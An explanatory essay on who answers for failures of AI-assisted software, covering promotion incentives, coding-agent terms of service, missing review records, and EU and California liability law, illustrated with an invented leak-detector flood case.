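AI is starting to help with postmortems. Google's tools can file the repairs listed in a postmortem and export the finished document. But drawing on experience as a reliability engineer at Anthropic, Palcuie (2026) explains in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that language models are excellent at reading logs but still struggle to distinguish causes from correlations. When AI drafts a postmortem, a person should therefore check that it hasn't named a change as the cause just because that change came right before the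 failure.

### Giving credit later and for different work

Builders may still rush if their promotion depends on the launch. A company could give them part of the credit at launch and decide on the rest after the system has been in use for a year. They would then have more reason to test unusual cases and write useful notes for the maintainer, even if they later moved to another team.

Hilton describes a similar practice at Google for handoffs rather than promotions. Before a service changes hands, both teams agree on how to measure success, such as fewer alerts or less manual work for each release. They expect to meet most or all of these criteria within three to six months. If they miss that target, they reconsider how to handle the developers' next service. A promotion committee could use the same evidence.

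The committee should be careful about treating a year without a disaster as proof of good work. Suppose 100 careful teams each have a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure in the first year, and 100 careless teams each have a 15 per cent chance. On average, 95 careful teams and 85 careless ones will have a clean record, so about 47 per cent of the teams with clean records will be careless. Evidence about smaller problems would help, as would asking the maintainers what they had to fix, because builders might otherwise get credit for repairs that maintainers made without anyone noticing.

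A long wait could also discourage useful but difficult projects. Builders would have reason to choose a simple system that was unlikely to fail, or to leave for a company that promoted people sooner. Adjusting for difficulty would reduce this problem, but it would give builders an incentive to exaggerate how difficult their projects were.

Promotion committees could also give more credit for prevention and maintenance, such as removing an old system safely or finding a serious fault before launch. Counting repairs would reward the people with the least reliable systems. Counting tests could lead to many useless ones. Practitioners have told researchers that documentation targets were becoming box-ticking exercises in much the same way. Detailed accounts from colleagues would be harder to inflate, although they would give popular people an advantage.

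Some companies already reward part of this work. Google gives engineers cash or time off for being on call outside normal hours, up to a limit. It also reserves at least half of its reliability engineers' time for engineering projects, including automation that prevents future work. These policies make maintenance more attractive, but they don't show whether a maintainer is as likely to be promoted as someone who launches a product. Nobody seems to have published a test of either promotion reform.

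### How a company could test these arrangements

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report an A/B test at Google in which on-call engineers received an AI-generated suggestion about the likely cause of an incident. The suggestions cut 10 per cent off the average time needed to limit the damage. A company could similarly assign services at random to compare those run by their builders with those supported by specialists, or early credit with delayed credit.

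If one service in ten had a serious failure each year and a reform cut that rate in half, the company would need about 870 services, split equally between the old and new arrangements, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Google may have enough services, but the insurer certainly doesn't.

A smaller company could measure more frequent problems, such as releases that engineers undo or decisions that adjusters overturn. It could also introduce a reform in some departments a few months before others. Because builders who answer for recorded failures have a new reason not to record them, the company would have to check a random sample of decisions in both groups to find out whether the reform helped customers.

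## How contracts and law assign responsibility

A company can decide whether to put builders on call or let maintainers refuse a launch. It has less say over the terms of a vendor's coding agent, and none over the law that applies when its software harms someone. Contracts and law mostly determine which company pays, and have much less effect on which people inside the company face consequences.

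### What the terms of service require

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. Providers typically give users the rights to a tool's output and make them responsible for checking that it is correct and legal. Under OpenAI's terms, for example, users own the output and must evaluate its accuracy, using human review where appropriate.

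Some terms also limit the provider's potential losses. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or an amount based on what the user has paid, whichever is greater. A user who had paid $60 and whose agent destroyed $50,000 worth of data could recover at most $100, if a court upheld the cap. Replit and Cursor require users to indemnify them, that is, to cover their losses from certain claims. OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims over output, but not if they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. That condition seems sensible because it gives customers a reason to leave the safeguards on.

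Treude thinks these terms make sense for an assistant that works under close supervision but fit less well when an agent plans and carries out large changes. The terms treat whatever the agent does as the user's own use of the product. Developers may see them only when they open an account, and the person who accepted them for a company may never review any code. Large customers can often negotiate, so the published terms are a provider's opening position and may differ from what a bank or an insurer has signed.

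### A duty that leaves no record

If users have to check an agent's work, it should be possible to find out later whether they did. Farrag and Saber looked for evidence of this in 121 archived documents, including the product documentation for four coding agents (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), GitHub's controls on changes to code, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They divided the work into nine events, from someone giving the agent a task to the finished change going into production. For each event, they compared the documentation with the providers' terms.

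Five of the nine events, including review and merging, do not appear in any of the 18 policy documents. Words for the other four appear, but with different meanings, such as "assignment" for the transfer of a contract to another company. The terms make users responsible for output in general, but do not connect that duty to any step at which an engineer could carry it out.

Farrag and Saber found no record that would show a user had done the required checking, for any of the four agents at any of the nine events. GitHub's audit log records that somebody submitted a review, but its documented fields do not show whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented on it. The log keeps these entries for only 180 days. A pull request's page usually shows who approved it, but not whether the approver read the code.

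Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but Cursor also offers an agent that can approve pull requests without a person. The customer sets a maximum level of risk, and the agent rates each change and can approve those below the limit, unless another AI reviewer reports a problem that needs human attention. A person's only contribution to an approval may therefore be a setting chosen months earlier, which is less involvement than in ritual approval, where someone at least clicks a button.

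Farrag and Saber do not call this a contradiction. On an ordinary reading of the contract, a customer who delegates the evaluation is still responsible for it, much as a builder is responsible for a subcontractor's work. But the record of approval looks the same whether a person or the agent made the judgement. In September 2026 GitHub announced a similar option, off by default, for Copilot's code review.

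Companies also decide how much checking humans do. The study identified 15 mechanisms that stop work until somebody or something has checked it, and customers can turn on, turn off or get permission to bypass 13 of them. An engineer's approval may therefore mean a lot at one company and almost nothing at another that uses the same agent.

The study is more reliable on what the documents contain than on what they lack. Farrag and Saber originally made eight claims that a vendor's documentation did not cover something, and other readers refuted five of them. The central finding is also a claim that something is missing, and although further readings confirmed it, Farrag and Saber tell readers to weigh it against those five errors.

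They also studied documents rather than what engineers do, and found no dispute in which a missing record decided the outcome. The nearest evidence about practice comes from a study they cite, in which Peralta and colleagues inspected 717 agent-written pull requests by hand. Only 15.4 per cent of the merged ones showed explicit involvement by a reviewer. More reviewers may have read the code without leaving a record, but a company could not prove later that they had.

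### The law in December 2026

Three laws are particularly relevant to a company that deploys AI in Europe or California.

| Law | Whom it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, and in some cases importers and sellers | To products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 |
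| California's AB 316 | Defendants who developed, modified or used the AI | Since 1 January 2026 |

The AI Act distinguishes a provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, from a deployer, which uses the system in its work. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Deployers must assign overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights.

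A job title will not be enough to show that a company has complied. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends recording who the reviewer is, what they can decide, when they should intervene and whom they should contact. The maintainer of the claims sorter probably would not have had enough authority, since they may have needed permission to switch it off.

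Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). This should make it harder for a company to turn a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants and then leave the original developer responsible for it.

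None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) shows that only one of the requested standards for high-risk AI had been published by then.

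The Act's high-risk category also leaves out much of this software. Farrag and Saber point out that the Act does not classify coding agents as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses, as adopted in 2024, includes pricing life and health insurance but not handling home insurance claims, so the claims sorter would probably not be high-risk either. Companies using such systems must still support their staff's AI literacy, though before the 2026 amendment softened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.

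Product liability is broader because it doesn't depend on whether a system is high-risk. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. DataGuidance's *EU* summary notes that the preamble specifically includes developers of AI systems. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

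The directive's original text covered products placed on the market after 9 December, while the old law continued only for those placed before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) set out a correction to "after 8 December".

Under the Directive, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It cannot do so if the defect comes from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company that stops maintaining its software after a handoff may therefore have to pay for the resulting harm. A manufacturer also can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, so a cap like the one in Anthropic's terms would not reduce a claim under the Directive.

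The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) is much narrower. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of other people or companies. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) floor analysis, business groups had worried that an earlier version might exclude such evidence, and amendments in September 2025 clarified that the bill does not.

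The practical effect may be small. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) analysis found no examples of this defence succeeding. It describes an attempt by Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity", but a British Columbia tribunal ordered it to pay $812.02. The law firm Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have reached the same result without AB 316.

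### A worked example

Suppose that in 2027 the insurer starts selling a leak detector that shuts off the water when a pipe bursts. The operating officer wants weekly software updates. In early 2028, a vendor's coding agent writes an update, and an engineer with dozens of changes to review approves it after six minutes. The update stops the valve from closing. A pipe bursts while a customer is on holiday, and the flood ruins the furniture.

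In a similar invented case in Camargo's *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026), a developer approves a model's faulty change without reading it closely, and a student cannot enrol as a result. Camargo distinguishes between who wrote the faulty code, who should have caught it and who owed the student a working service. In the flood, the agent wrote the code. The engineer should have caught the fault, but so should whoever designed a release process that relied on a six-minute review. The insurer owed the customer a working valve.

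If this happens in the EU, the customer can claim against the insurer as the manufacturer, without knowing that an agent or an engineer was involved. The insurer can't reduce the claim by showing that the vendor contributed to the damage. If the customer presents a plausible case, a court can order the insurer to disclose relevant evidence. If the insurer does not comply, the court must presume that the detector was defective, though the insurer could then try to rebut the presumption.

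It is less clear whether the customer could also claim against the vendor. The Directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable, and the code the agent wrote is part of the detector, but the agent itself isn't. The vendor could argue that it supplied a tool, which the insurer used to make its own component. If a court disagreed, the customer could recover the full amount from either company.

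An insurer that has paid claims can try to recover the money from the vendor, but their contract may limit how much it gets. Suppose the faulty update leads to 300 claims averaging €3,000, or €900,000 in total, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees of €60,000. If national law upholds the cap, the insurer recovers less than 7 per cent of its loss even if it wins.

In California, the customer could sue both companies for negligence but would have to show that they had been careless. Neither company could defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted autonomously. The vendor could still present evidence that the insurer's engineer had approved the change without reading it properly, and the insurer could argue that the vendor knew its agent made such mistakes. A jury might also act like the mock jurors who assigned some of an AI's fault to the victim or user when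 they could no longer blame the AI.

Under the Directive, the customer's rights depend heavily on what kind of harm the software caused.

| What faulty software did | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Caused a flood that ruined household furniture | Yes |
| Erased a customer's family photographs | Yes, because the customer did not use them for work |
| Ruined equipment used only for work | No |
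| Delayed an insurance payment | No, if the customer only lost money |

The last row describes much of what the claims sorter did. Its customers would have to rely on their insurance contracts or on other national law, even though the sorter might have harmed far more people than one faulty leak detector could.

Record-keeping is mostly up to the insurer in this example, because the coding agent isn't high-risk and Article 26's six-month rule therefore doesn't apply. But a customer has three years to sue after learning about the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and can usually start a case up to ten years after the product went on sale. An audit log kept for 180 days covers about 5 per cent of that ten-year period. An insurer that expects to defend its conduct should keep its test results and approvals for much longer.

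The law may not penalize an insurer for keeping few records. The insurer's duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which may not include a log that was deleted on schedule. A court could still presume a defect if the customer shows that one is likely and faces excessive difficulty in proving it.

The engineer will probably not have to pay the customer, because the Directive applies to businesses that make, import or supply products, and courts usually hold employers responsible for mistakes their staff make at work. The engineer is more likely to face a warning, a lost promotion or dismissal, and the missing records would make these hard to contest. The company can see whose name is on the approval, but it may have no record of how many other changes the engineer had to review that day. An engineer who had read the code carefully and made an honest mistake could not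 prove it.

Engineers may accept this responsibility even when the code does not feel like theirs. Camargo cites an experiment by Seo and colleagues in which 30 participants felt less ownership of code as AI contributed more to it, but their willingness to be accountable for production systems changed comparatively little.

### Whether liability reaches the people who decide to launch

The California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that liability leads companies to invest in testing and monitoring because they might otherwise have to pay for harm. That pressure can reach the operating officer in several ways. A liability insurer can raise the company's premium or refuse cover until it sees better tests. The finance department can charge the €900,000 to the officer's budget. The board can cut the officer's bonus, and directors have their own reason to ask questions because shareholders sometimes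 sue boards that ignored serious risks. An officer who expects any of this has a reason to delay an unsafe update.

But insurance can also protect the officer from the cost. If the company's policy pays everything above the first €100,000, the company pays only 11 per cent of the claims. The insurer may recover the rest later by raising premiums, and the finance department might spread that increase across every division. Since customers have three years to sue, the officer, like the builders in the ten-week example, may also have moved to another job before the claims arrive.

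A lawsuit may not reveal the officer's part in the failure either. Under the Directive, the customer must show that the valve was defective, but doesn't need the email in which the officer demanded weekly updates. Courts must also limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. A negligence case is more likely to expose the decision, because the customer must show what the company did wrong. But negligence is harder to prove, and the company can settle early, as Uber did after the Tempe crash. Cases under the Directive may therefore reveal less about who decided to launch, even though they compensate customers more reliably. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could affect such decisions more directly, because the state is asking for court-ordered changes as well as money.

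Baker Botts recommends that companies respond to AB 316 by checking their vendors, documenting deployments and allocating responsibility clearly in contracts. The first two steps could prevent harm, but the third may only change who pays for it. Managers can similarly shift responsibility to an engineer on their staff by requiring the engineer's sign-off and then treating the engineer as the person who decided to launch.

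Article 26 offers some protection against this by requiring that people who oversee high-risk systems have authority and support. A company that gave this job to a powerless maintainer would break that rule, and after a failure the maintainer could point to it and ask who had the power to stop the system. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* reports that a separate California law, SB 53, protects employees of the largest AI developers when they report risks. Neither law would help the insurer's engineer, whose coding agent isn't high-risk and whose employer isn't a large AI developer.

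There is little evidence yet on which argument is right, because the Directive is only now taking effect and the AI Act's high-risk duties are a year away. Liability will probably make companies more careful about sudden, expensive failures that customers can easily trace to a product. It is less likely to prevent silent failures like the claims sorter's, where customers may never learn that software caused the delay.

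Whether it changes the operating officer's behaviour depends largely on what the company records and rewards. The insurer could keep a launch record of who set the update schedule, which test results they had seen and who had objected. It could also hold back part of the officer's bonus until most claims are likely to have arrived. After the flood, the board could compare the officer's decision to demand weekly updates with the engineer's six-minute review, and refuse to pay the rest of the bonus if it found the officer at fault.
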